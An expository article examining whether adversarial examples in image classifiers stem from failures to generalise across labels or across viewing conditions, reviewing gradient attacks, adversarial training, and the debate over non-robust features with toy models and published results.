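# Do adversarial examples come from failing to generalise across labels or across viewing conditions?

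## Adversarial examples, labels and viewing conditions

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has changed, usually slightly, by searching for an alteration that makes the model err while the correct answer stays the same. In the best-known cases, a neural network correctly names the object in a photograph, a program adjusts the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network then names something else, often with high confidence. This happens even when a network is highly accurate on ordinary images it was not trained on. Such accuracy is the usual evidence that a network has generalised, so the errors raise the question of what it failed to generalise.

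Adversarial examples may come from a failure to generalise across labels, the classes such as "chair" or "panda" that a network learns to name. The network may have learned a difference between chairs and tables that holds throughout its training photographs but is not the difference people have in mind. Adversarial examples may instead come from a failure to generalise across viewing conditions (viewpoint, lighting, distance and camera settings), which alter a picture of a chair but leave it a picture of a chair. A network may separate chairs from tables well in the conditions it trained on and make mistakes when they change. The errors may also occur without either failure. The distinction matters in practice because better labels would address the first failure and more varied photographs the second, while possibly neither would help with the remaining errors.

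Researchers have not settled what causes adversarial examples. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) called it an open question and listed proposed causes, including the tilt or curvature of the boundary between classes, shifts in the data, too little data, and the computational difficulty of learning a robust rule. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), theorists still disagreed about whether even a perfect classifier must have adversarial examples.

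### Classifiers, losses and the size of a change

An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$, represented as a list of pixel values, and returns one of $k$ labels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. A neural network classifier with parameters $\theta$ computes a probability for each label and returns the most probable one. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the network does on image $x$ when the correct label is $y$. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to $y$. It is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

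Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the average loss over images drawn from the training distribution. It uses the gradient, which gives how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. An attacker instead holds $\theta$ fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x L$, and changes the image in a direction that increases the loss.

How small a change $\delta$ is depends on the ruler. Two are common:

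$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary distance, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. They can rank two changes in opposite orders. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, moving every value of a 224 by 224 colour picture by one step is invisible, and has an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.004 and an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.5. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 has size 1 in both norms, so it is the larger change in $\ell_\infty$ and the smaller in $\ell_2$.

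Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the standard reason for using $\ell_\infty$. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer, so a classifier should not respond to differences smaller than the camera or file format preserves. The limit is still a convenience, since it covers only one of many sets of changes that plainly preserve the label. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, mention rotations, translations and smooth distortions, and hold that the right set of allowed changes depends on the application. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input at a very small distance from a real one.

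### The discovery of 2013

People had fooled classifiers on purpose for years before anyone tried it on deep networks. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam message past a linear filter without making it much harder to read. Spammers misspelled the words that filters penalised and added words typical of honest mail. Biggio and Roli object to the common practice of dating the field from work on image recognition.

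That work began with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who gave adversarial examples their name. They took a correctly classified image $x$, chose a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change that would produce it:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l,$$

with every pixel of $x+r$ kept between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute for a neural network. They therefore minimised a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the loss for label $l$, using a standard gradient-based optimiser, and searched for the weight that gave the least distortion. They tried this on small networks trained on MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), on the ImageNet classifier AlexNet, and on a large network trained on images from YouTube. It worked on every sample they tried. In one set of pictures, AlexNet labelled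 every altered image an ostrich.

Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size, and testing with random noise can miss this vulnerability altogether.

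A common argument for deep networks was that they generalise far from their training data, for instance to a new view of a familiar object, which people see as similar but which is distant in pixel values. Researchers took it for granted that the networks also generalised to images close to the training data, so it was a surprise when Szegedy and colleagues found that they did not. An adversarial perturbation changes pixel values very little, whereas a change of viewpoint usually changes them a lot. This seems to count against explaining adversarial examples as a failure to generalise across viewpoints, but it is not decisive, because pixel distance is a poor measure of how unusual an image is.

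They also found that the errors carry over from one network to another. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Altered digits made for one network produced 5.9% errors in the other, a modest increase over the 2.4% from random noise of the same size. When they scaled up the alterations to a standard deviation of 0.1, errors in the other network rose to 43%, while random noise of that size produced only 2.7%. Accidents of a single training run cannot easily explain this. The cause must involve something that the two halves of the data share or that training does to both networks.

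### Two attacks

The 2013 search was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, which follows from a short calculation. Close to $x$, a small change $\eta$ alters the loss by roughly the sum, over all pixels, of the change to the pixel times the slope of the loss at that pixel. If no pixel may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the largest increase comes from moving every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, upward where the slope is positive and downward where it is negative. The result is the fast gradient sign method:

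$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The increase in loss is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes, so it can become large when there are very many pixels, even if each one barely changes. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain adversarial examples, which they attributed to networks behaving too much like linear functions. For a truly linear classifier, the step is exact. A logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate had a 99% error rate after one step with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is clearly visible, but MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and people read the altered ones without difficulty. Goodfellow and colleagues also changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, which corresponds to the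 smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

For deep networks the straight-line approximation fails after a short distance, and several small steps do better than one large one. Projected gradient descent repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $\Pi$ returns the point to the nearest allowed image whenever a step has left the set. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit this amounts to clipping: any pixel that has drifted more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value goes back to the limit. The idea of stepping and projecting was already present in security research. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013, used it to slip malicious PDF files past detectors while staying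 within a maximum distance of the original file.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the method the standard test. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at different places with very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture allows for isolated points with higher loss that the search never reaches. The attack was still in use in 2026, when *Geometry Is Not Robustness* studied the path it follows.

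Mądry and colleagues also turned the attack into a way of training:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big( \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big).$$

In adversarial training, the inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum adjusts the network to withstand it. The result is usually measured by robust accuracy, the accuracy on inputs perturbed by a stated attack within a stated size limit. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) reported that its best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, reached 46% against the strongest attacks it tested. Measured robust accuracy is always an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack may find errors that this one missed.

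Madan and colleagues instead report the attack rate, which is the share of correctly classified inputs near which a search finds a misclassified one. Attack rate and robust accuracy are easy to convert into each other if the search and the size limit are the same. For example, a network with 90% ordinary accuracy and an attack rate of 70% has a robust accuracy of 27%, because the search fails for 30% of the inputs the network classifies correctly.

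### What an image depends on

To separate labels from viewing conditions, it helps to write down where an image comes from:

$$x = g(y, o, v, n).$$

Here $y$ is the label, $o$ is the particular object (one specific chair, for example), $v$ is the viewing parameters, and $n$ is the random noise that the sensor adds. The function $g$ turns these into pixels. It is ordinarily a camera, but in many experiments it is a rendering program. Perfect classification would mean recovering $y$ from the image $x$ for any $o$, $v$ and $n$.

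Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, use a model of nearly this form. The class and identity of the object fix its "core" features, while "style" features, such as viewpoint, brightness, rotation and image quality, can shift between training and use. The image is a function of both. They admit that the line between core and style depends on the task. For example, being grey might be part of being an elephant, or it might be a property that could change while the animal remained an elephant.

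Statisticians call a quantity like $v$ a nuisance because it affects the data but is not what they want to find out. Soatto and Chiuso (2014), in *Visual Representations*, distinguish invariance to a nuisance from insensitivity to it. An output is invariant to a transformation if the transformation does not change it, and insensitive if small transformations change it only slightly. An output that changes slightly with each degree of rotation in viewpoint is therefore insensitive, but a sixty-degree rotation may still change it enough to put it in another class.

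$v$ and $y$ are physically harder to separate than the equation suggests. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) uses the example of viewpoint and shape. A description of an image that stayed the same under every change of viewpoint could not distinguish one white object from another, because much of the evidence about shape is in how appearance varies with viewpoint. Lighting and surface reflectance are entangled in the same way. A network therefore has to work out both $v$ and $y$ at least roughly, and it can do this well in one range of conditions and badly in another.

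With the equation in hand, call an error a *viewing-condition-level failure* when the network is right about an object under familiar conditions $v$ and wrong about the same object under unfamiliar conditions $v'$:

$$f(g(y,o,v,n)) = y, \qquad f(g(y,o,v',n)) \neq y.$$

An error is a *label-level failure* when it comes from what the network has learned to treat as the difference between the labels. A perturbation that removes or reverses the pattern the network relies on can cause such an error without changing $o$ or $v$. Neither term is standard.

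Madan and colleagues trained networks on rendered objects with camera and light positions drawn from a fixed range, then searched for errors within that range. They found an error for over 71% of the images they attacked by moving the camera, with an average change of 1.83% in camera position. Because the changed views stayed within the training range, they count as familiar, and these errors are not viewing-condition-level failures in the sense just given. That classification depends on whether the conditions were well represented in training, not on which variable the attacker changes.

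Errors inside the familiar range need not be label-level failures either. Suppose a network relies on exactly the features people use but has placed the boundary between two labels very slightly wrong. If most images lie near the boundary, as Madan and colleagues argue they do when images have many dimensions, a search from almost any starting point will find a misplaced spot. The network then errs under familiar conditions even though it has learned the right difference between the labels. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* goes further and attributes adversarial examples to the geometry of the models themselves, calling them more than a by-product of insufficient generalisation. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* cites proofs that even a perfect classifier has adversarial examples on some idealised data, but need not have them on data packed tightly enough.

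A pixel perturbation does not fit naturally among the arguments of $g$. It could count as sensor noise, since noise can in principle take any value, but a real sensor would almost never produce the particular pattern that an attack finds. The altered image $x + \delta$ will therefore usually lie outside the image manifold, the set of images that the data-generating process can produce. Biggio and colleagues met a similar problem in their PDF work. Plain gradient descent could move into regions that contained hardly any real data, where the classifier's output meant little, so they added a term that pulled the search back towards files resembling real ones. Experiments can test whether image attacks depend on leaving the manifold, but whatever they show, an input can be unusual even when its viewing conditions are ordinary.

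A single error can be a failure of both kinds when a viewing condition goes along with a label in training. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen trained a network to tell whether a person in a photograph wears glasses, after lowering the image quality of the training photographs with glasses. The network made about 2% errors on new photographs prepared in the same way, and 65% when the researchers reversed the link between quality and glasses. Image quality is a viewing condition, and the errors appeared when it changed. But the network evidently used poor quality as a sign of glasses, which is a mistake about the label. Separating the two failures requires data in which the viewing condition and the label vary independently.

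### Two senses of generalising across labels

The phrase "generalising across labels" has two meanings. So far it has meant learning the right difference between one label and another. It can also mean applying an invariance learned on some labels to the rest. For example, a network trained on images of thousands of dogs in every kind of light, but only five badgers, all in daylight, would generalise in this second sense if it recognised a badger at dusk.

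Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, study this and supply a measure for it. Let $x'$ be a version of $x$ after a random nuisance transformation, such as a rotation, and let $\hat P(\cdot \mid x)$ be the probabilities that the network assigns to all the labels. Perfect invariance means $\hat P(\cdot \mid x) = \hat P(\cdot \mid x')$. The shortfall is the average of

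$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\hat P(\cdot \mid x')\big),$$

a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they agree. Computed for one label at a time, it shows where an invariance holds and where it gives out. They found that networks were much less invariant on labels with few training examples.

Misreading a badger at dusk counts as a failure to generalise across viewing conditions, even though dusk is common in training images with other labels. Whether a viewing condition is familiar therefore has to be judged separately for each label. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) studies the same situation with viewpoints, where the training data include the category and the viewpoint but never the two together.

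### A toy case of label-level failure

Small artificial problems show that the two failures can occur separately. The problem for labels adapts an example by Tsipras and colleagues. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let an input consist of 100 numbers, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $0.2y$ and standard deviation 1. Any single number is nearly useless for predicting the label, because its noise is five times its signal. But the average of all 100 has mean $0.2y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. Its mean is therefore two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and a classifier that returns the sign of the average is right 97.7% of the time.

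Shifting every number by 0.4 against the label moves the mean of the average to $-0.2y$, two standard deviations on the wrong side, and accuracy drops to 2.3%. The fast gradient sign method would find exactly this perturbation with $\varepsilon = 0.4$, because the slope of the average has the same sign for every number. No individual number looks suspicious afterwards, since 0.4 is less than half of its ordinary noise. If each of the 100 numbers instead moves up or down by 0.4 at random, the shifts nearly cancel and accuracy stays at about 96.8%. This toy example reproduces the contrast between random noise and adversarial perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues found with handwritten digits.

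With more inputs, a smaller shift in each one can reverse the classifier's accuracy. If there are 10,000 numbers, a mean of $0.02y$ gives the same 97.7% accuracy, and a shift of 0.04 reduces it to 2.3%. More generally, in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026), a disturbance that exchanges the two classes' distributions turns an accuracy of $A$ into $1 - A$.

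The classifier is wrong about a shifted input only if something besides the 100 numbers determines the label. If the numbers alone determined it, a shifted input would look just like a genuine member of the other class, and calling it one would be correct. So suppose there is a further input that always equals $y$ and that the classifier ignores. A classifier that read only this input would always be right, even under the attack, because a shift of 0.4 cannot change the input's sign. The average is then a non-robust feature, meaning a pattern that predicts the label on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse. Nothing in the example corresponds to a viewing condition, so photographing more views would be irrelevant.

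The toy example shows that such an error is possible, but not that training would produce it, because training for accuracy would favour the perfect input. Tsipras and colleagues instead make that input right only 95% of the time, so the average of the weak inputs is more accurate and a classifier must rely on it to maximise accuracy. They prove that in their setting a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy against a shift of twice the mean. They also point out that classifiers trained on separate samples would all rely on the same weak inputs, so the same perturbation would fool them all. This might explain why adversarial digits made for one MNIST network also fooled a network trained on other images.

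### A toy case of viewing-condition-level failure

For viewing conditions two numbers are enough. Let

$$x = (y + v,\; v),$$

where $v$ is the brightness of the scene. The first number mixes label and brightness, and the second records brightness alone, as a patch of blank wall might. In training, $v$ ranges from $-0.5$ to $0.5$. The first number then lies between 0.5 and 1.5 when $y = +1$ and between $-1.5$ and $-0.5$ when $y = -1$, so the rule "take the sign of the first number" makes no mistakes. The rule "take the sign of the first number minus the second" makes none either. The training data give no reason to prefer one to the other, and the first is simpler.

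When the scene darkens to $v = -1.5$ with $y = +1$, the input is $(-0.5, -1.5)$. The simple rule, which uses the sign of the first number, gives the wrong label, but the difference between the two numbers is still $+1$, which has the right sign. This error occurs without anyone searching for a perturbation of the pixels. The simple rule fails for any $y = +1$ scene darker than $-1$ and any $y = -1$ scene brighter than $+1$. If training had covered brightness from $-2$ to 2, the rule would have been wrong a quarter of the time, and a learning method would have had a reason to drop it.

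Neither rule is fragile inside the training range, since an attacker must change at least one of the numbers by 0.5 or more to make either rule err. The simple rule is weakest at the edge of the range, where the first number is only 0.5 from zero. The difference rule fails when the attacker moves the two numbers 0.5 in opposite directions. The difference rule works at any brightness, but its worst case against small perturbations is no better than the simple rule's. Learning to handle new viewing conditions would therefore not by itself make a network robust to small perturbations.

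Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen give a similar two-dimensional example, in which a style feature runs along a slanted direction. An almost horizontal boundary separates their training classes with no errors. When they shift the style of one class, the same boundary misclassifies more than half of the test points.

### What each hypothesis predicts

These cases suggest varying the familiarity of the conditions, their novelty, the labels, and the variety of views in training. Richer labels are more detailed or more accurate than the usual single class name. One reason to try them comes from *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces* (2018), which suggests that an algorithm may need several classes to capture what people treat as one concept. Richer labels would help with a label-level failure only if the misused pattern cannot predict them. In the toy case with 100 numbers,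 a finer label that the average predicted just as well would leave the classifier just as fragile.

Adding more varied views usually means adding more images, and the extra images could produce a gain by themselves. To remove this confound, the predictions below assume that the number of images stays the same. Each prediction also considers one kind of failure in isolation, though a real network may have several at once.

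| If the errors come from… | Familiar conditions | New conditions | Richer labels | More varied views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what the network treats as the difference between labels | Small perturbations cause many errors | Perturbations still cause errors; the change of view adds few of its own | Fewer errors, provided the misused pattern cannot predict the new labels | Little change, unless the new views break the link between pattern and label |
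| a change of viewing conditions | Few errors, even when an attacker searches for them | Many errors with no perturbation of the pixels | Little change | Fewer errors within the added range; errors remain beyond it |
| neither (a slightly misplaced boundary, or the geometry of high dimensions) | A search finds errors close to most correctly classified images, though random test images give few | Perturbations still cause errors; the change of view adds few of its own | Little change | Little change |

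## Features that predict the label but that people do not use

In the toy problem with 100 noisy numbers, a classifier became accurate by using an average that a small shift could reverse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that photographs contain similar patterns and that networks become vulnerable by learning them. Training for accuracy does not favour ears or a tail over a faint texture that predicts "dog" just as well. If this is right, the network has generalised well from its training images, but it tells the labels apart in a way that people do not. This is the best-supported account of adversarial examples as label-level failures, because Ilyas and colleagues tested it with specially built training sets.

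### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Take a problem with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as how furry it looks, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. A feature is $\rho$-useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0.$$

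It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has made the most damaging change $\delta$ in the allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature has a $\rho$ clearly above zero on ordinary data, but the attacker can push its average agreement with the label below zero. In the toy problem, the rescaled average of the 100 numbers has a usefulness of 0.89, and a shift of 0.4 lowers it to −0.89. The extra input that always equals the label has a usefulness of 1, and the same shift lowers it only to 0.6.

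Features that are useful but easy to reverse arise when the data vary much less in one direction than in another. Ilyas and colleagues analyse this for two normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$, for which the best classifier is the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Suppose the label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$, a wide measurement has mean $y$ and standard deviation 1, and an independent narrow measurement has mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation 0.1. They are equally informative, but the classifier gives the narrow one ten times the weight. An attacker must move the wide measurement by 2 to reverse its mean, but the narrow one by only 0.2. Ilyas and colleagues prove that adversarial training against small attacks learns the correct means but overestimates the variances, which lowers the weight of narrow measurements most.

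The formal definition of a non-robust feature is broader than the idea behind it. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls it vacuous because for any robust feature there is a fragile one that agrees with it on all the data and differs only elsewhere, so every dataset has non-robust features. Gabriel Goh pointed out that adding a useless, fragile feature to a useful, robust one can also produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such mixtures but reply that their experiments rule them out, so the case depends on those experiments.

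### A training set that makes ordinary training robust

If networks are fragile because their training images contain fragile features, removing those features should make ordinary training produce a robust network. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to choose them. For CIFAR-10, the procedure was:

1. Train a network adversarially, and let $g(x)$ be the activations in its last layer before the output. These are the features it uses to choose a label.
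2. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Change the pixels of the starting image over 1,000 steps of gradient descent, so as to minimise $\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$, where $x_r$ is the changed image.
4. Put $x_r$ in the new training set with the label $y$.

The starting image is chosen at random so that any features the robust network ignores have no connection with $y$ and, on average, do not predict it. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a fresh network on the new images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The attacks were limited in $\ell_2$ size. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by a little over two of the 255 brightness steps.

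| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, size 0.25 | Robust accuracy, size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, images made with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, images made with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2%, so ordinary training does not produce an equally fragile network from every dataset. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) use this result to argue against any theory that blames a single ingredient of training, such as the architecture or the optimiser, regardless of the data. The new network was still much less robust than the one that guided the construction. Part of this gap came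 from converting the training images, since the new network's robust accuracy at size 0.25 was 62.5% on test images converted the same way.

Later tests with stronger attacks were less favourable. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the robust training set and tested the resulting networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. Accuracy was 18.9% at an $\ell_2$ size of 0.5, close to the original result. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255, it was 12.4%, compared with 14.4% under projected gradient descent. This limit allows $\ell_2$ changes of up to 0.87, so some of the drop from 18.9% reflects a larger attack. Li and colleagues conclude that vulnerability does not come from the data alone. The original experiment is compatible with that conclusion, but it cannot show that removing fragile features would be enough to make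 a network robust.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

In the better-known experiment, only the fragile features of the training images match their labels. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and chose a target label for each training image. They used 100 steps of projected gradient descent to make the network assign that label, keeping the change to the image within an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.5, and saved the altered image under the target label. A picture of a deer that the network now classifies as a dog is labelled "dog" in the new training set, though a person still sees an ordinary deer. They then trained a fresh network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

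When the target labels were chosen at random, the fresh network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When a fixed rule moved every class to the next one in the list, it classified 43.7% correctly. On a version of ImageNet reduced to nine groups of animals, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. The CIFAR-10 networks also scored 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, so the result does not depend on the original test photographs.

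The fixed rule gives the stricter test. Every deer in the new training set is labelled "dog", so a network that learned what deer look like would classify deer as dogs, and would do worse than chance on correctly labelled photographs. Ilyas and colleagues measured this by also scoring the network on test photographs whose labels they had changed by the same rule. Its predictions matched the changed labels 16.2% of the time and the correct ones 43.7% of the time, so it had mostly learned the perturbations. When they made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the newly trained network's predictions matched the changed labels 65.5% of the time and the correct ones only 5.8%. The small changes made with the robust network evidently contained too little for the new network to learn from, so it learned what the animals look like.

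### What the relabelling experiment proves

The argument depends on the fresh network having learned from the perturbations rather than from the visible content of the pictures. That premise is not entirely safe when the target labels are random. Engstrom and colleagues explain the problem, which Goh had raised, with a feature equal to 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels make the feature's average agreement with the label zero. If the attack moves the feature by 0.1 towards the target, the average agreement becomes 0.1, and a network could learn a perfectly robust feature from that. Under the fixed rule, the feature starts at −1 relative to the assigned label, and the attack can raise it only to −0.9. Because the feature still disagrees with the label, the 43.7% cannot come from this kind of leakage.

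The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs of the target class. If the attack had only exploited an accident in the original network's training, a new network trained on the altered photographs would have learned nothing that helped it classify the test photographs. The original network also responds to these patterns, because they changed its answers.

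The experiment does not show how much of the original network's 95.3% accuracy depends on these patterns. The 43.7% measures what a network can achieve with them when everything visible misleads it. A network could get most of its ordinary accuracy from ears and tails and still be vulnerable to attacks on the other features it uses. The conclusion also covers only the kind of adversarial example used in the training set, and Ilyas and colleagues say in a footnote that adversarial examples may have other causes.

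In another comment on the paper, Eric Wallace suggested that the fresh network was copying the old one (distillation). He showed that networks can also learn from pictures that a model has mislabelled without any attack. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the experiments work when the two networks have different architectures, so the fresh network cannot be copying the old one's parameters. They add that it may well be copying the old one's features, but that this is their own hypothesis. They give the example of a mediocre network that labels pictures with green backgrounds as frogs. A second network trained on those labels will learn to connect green with frogs, and will do better than chance on real photographs because frogs often sit on something green.

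Some non-robust features may be properties of the scene that go along with a label, such as a green background with frogs or a blue sky with aeroplanes. Nakkiran suggests that an attack may turn a dog into a "plane" partly by making the picture bluer. Poor image quality went along with glasses in a similar way in Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's experiment. However, unfamiliar viewing conditions do not explain the errors, because the attacked pictures were the network's own training images.

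### Adversarial examples that teach a network nothing

If separately trained networks share fragile features, as Tsipras and colleagues argued, a perturbation made for one should often fool the others. Ilyas and colleagues checked this by training five architectures on the relabelled pictures. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from those pictures.

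Nakkiran turned this around and built adversarial examples that fool one network and no other. The ordinary attack on a network $f$ lowers the loss $L(f, x, t)$ for the target label $t$. Nakkiran trained ten more networks $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ of the same design and lowered

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y),$$

where $y$ is the correct label. The added term penalises any change that would make the other ten networks err. If making a dog bluer moves all the networks towards "plane", the search has to avoid it and find something that only $f$ responds to. The attack still succeeded on $f$ 99.3% of the time under an $\ell_2$ limit. It gave the target label in a newly trained network 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the ordinary attack. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the transfer rate fell from 52.1% to 0.8%.

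Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule, which assigned each class the next label in the list. In the table, "correct labels" means accuracy on ordinary test photographs, and "moved labels" means agreement with that rule.

| How the training pictures were made | Correct labels | Moved labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, $\ell_2$ size 0.5 (Ilyas and colleagues) | 43.7% | 16.2% |
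| Ordinary attack, $\ell_2$ size 2.5 (Nakkiran) | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Ordinary attack, $\ell_\infty$ size 8/255 (Nakkiran) | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring attack, $\ell_2$ size 2.5 (Nakkiran) | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Non-transferring attack, $\ell_\infty$ size 8/255 (Nakkiran) | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With the non-transferring attack, the fresh network learned only the visible content. The adversarial examples from this attack work on the network they were made for, but contain no pattern that helps classify new photographs. Nakkiran calls them "bugs" and says they are abundant.

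Nakkiran also built a problem that has no fragile directions, yet networks trained on it still become fragile. Each image is all black or all white, with pixel values of −1 or 1 plus up to 0.1 of random noise, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a standard network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, before it had begun to fit the wrong labels. It became fragile because memorising those labels put its boundary in the wrong places.

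Engstrom and colleagues welcomed both results. They wrote that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that some do, so fixing the bugs will not by itself make networks robust. They also took the non-transferring examples as support for the link between transfer and features, since networks learned nothing from perturbations that did not transfer. In reply to a worry that the ordinary attack might add only a slight trace of real features, they pointed to the 43.7% against 16.2%, arguing that if the trace were slight, the fresh network would have followed the visible content. This reply is weaker than it looks, because in Nakkiran's own run with the ordinary $\ell_\infty$ attack, the fresh network followed the visible content more often, by 40.4% to 23.7%. Its accuracy with correct labels was still more than twice the chance rate, which shows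 that the perturbations contained useful patterns.

Both kinds of adversarial example therefore exist, and the disagreement is about how much each matters. Examples that transfer between networks and that a new network can learn from fit a label-level failure, while those with neither property fit a slightly misplaced boundary better. The second kind is so common that a network might still have errors close to most images even if it stopped using fragile features. However, an attacker who cannot see inside a network depends on transfer, and so will mostly exploit features.

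### Whether the features are useful for anything else

Li and colleagues accept that non-robust features help a network trained on labels, but doubt that this makes them real features of the images. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark added to the training pictures of one class, which then predicts that class perfectly. They propose that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways. They tried three methods that train without labels: contrastive learning, where a network learns to match two altered versions of the same picture; masked image modelling, where it fills in missing patches; and diffusion, where it removes added noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal features and measured its accuracy as a fraction of what the same method achieved when trained on the original photographs.

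On CIFAR-10 pictures made with a robust network, this fraction was at least 0.79 for every method, including ordinary training with labels. On pictures made with an ordinary network, training with labels still worked well, but the fraction fell to 0.43 for contrastive learning and to 0.31 for the worst method. Li and colleagues describe non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one way of training.

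The way the pictures were made suggests a simpler explanation. Li and colleagues followed the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues, which starts from a random training image. Pictures made this way with an ordinary network still look like the starting image, so their visible content is unrelated to their label. A method that trains without labels will mostly learn that visible content, and nothing in its training favours keeping a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting the label. The low scores could therefore mean that the pattern is faint rather than uninformative.

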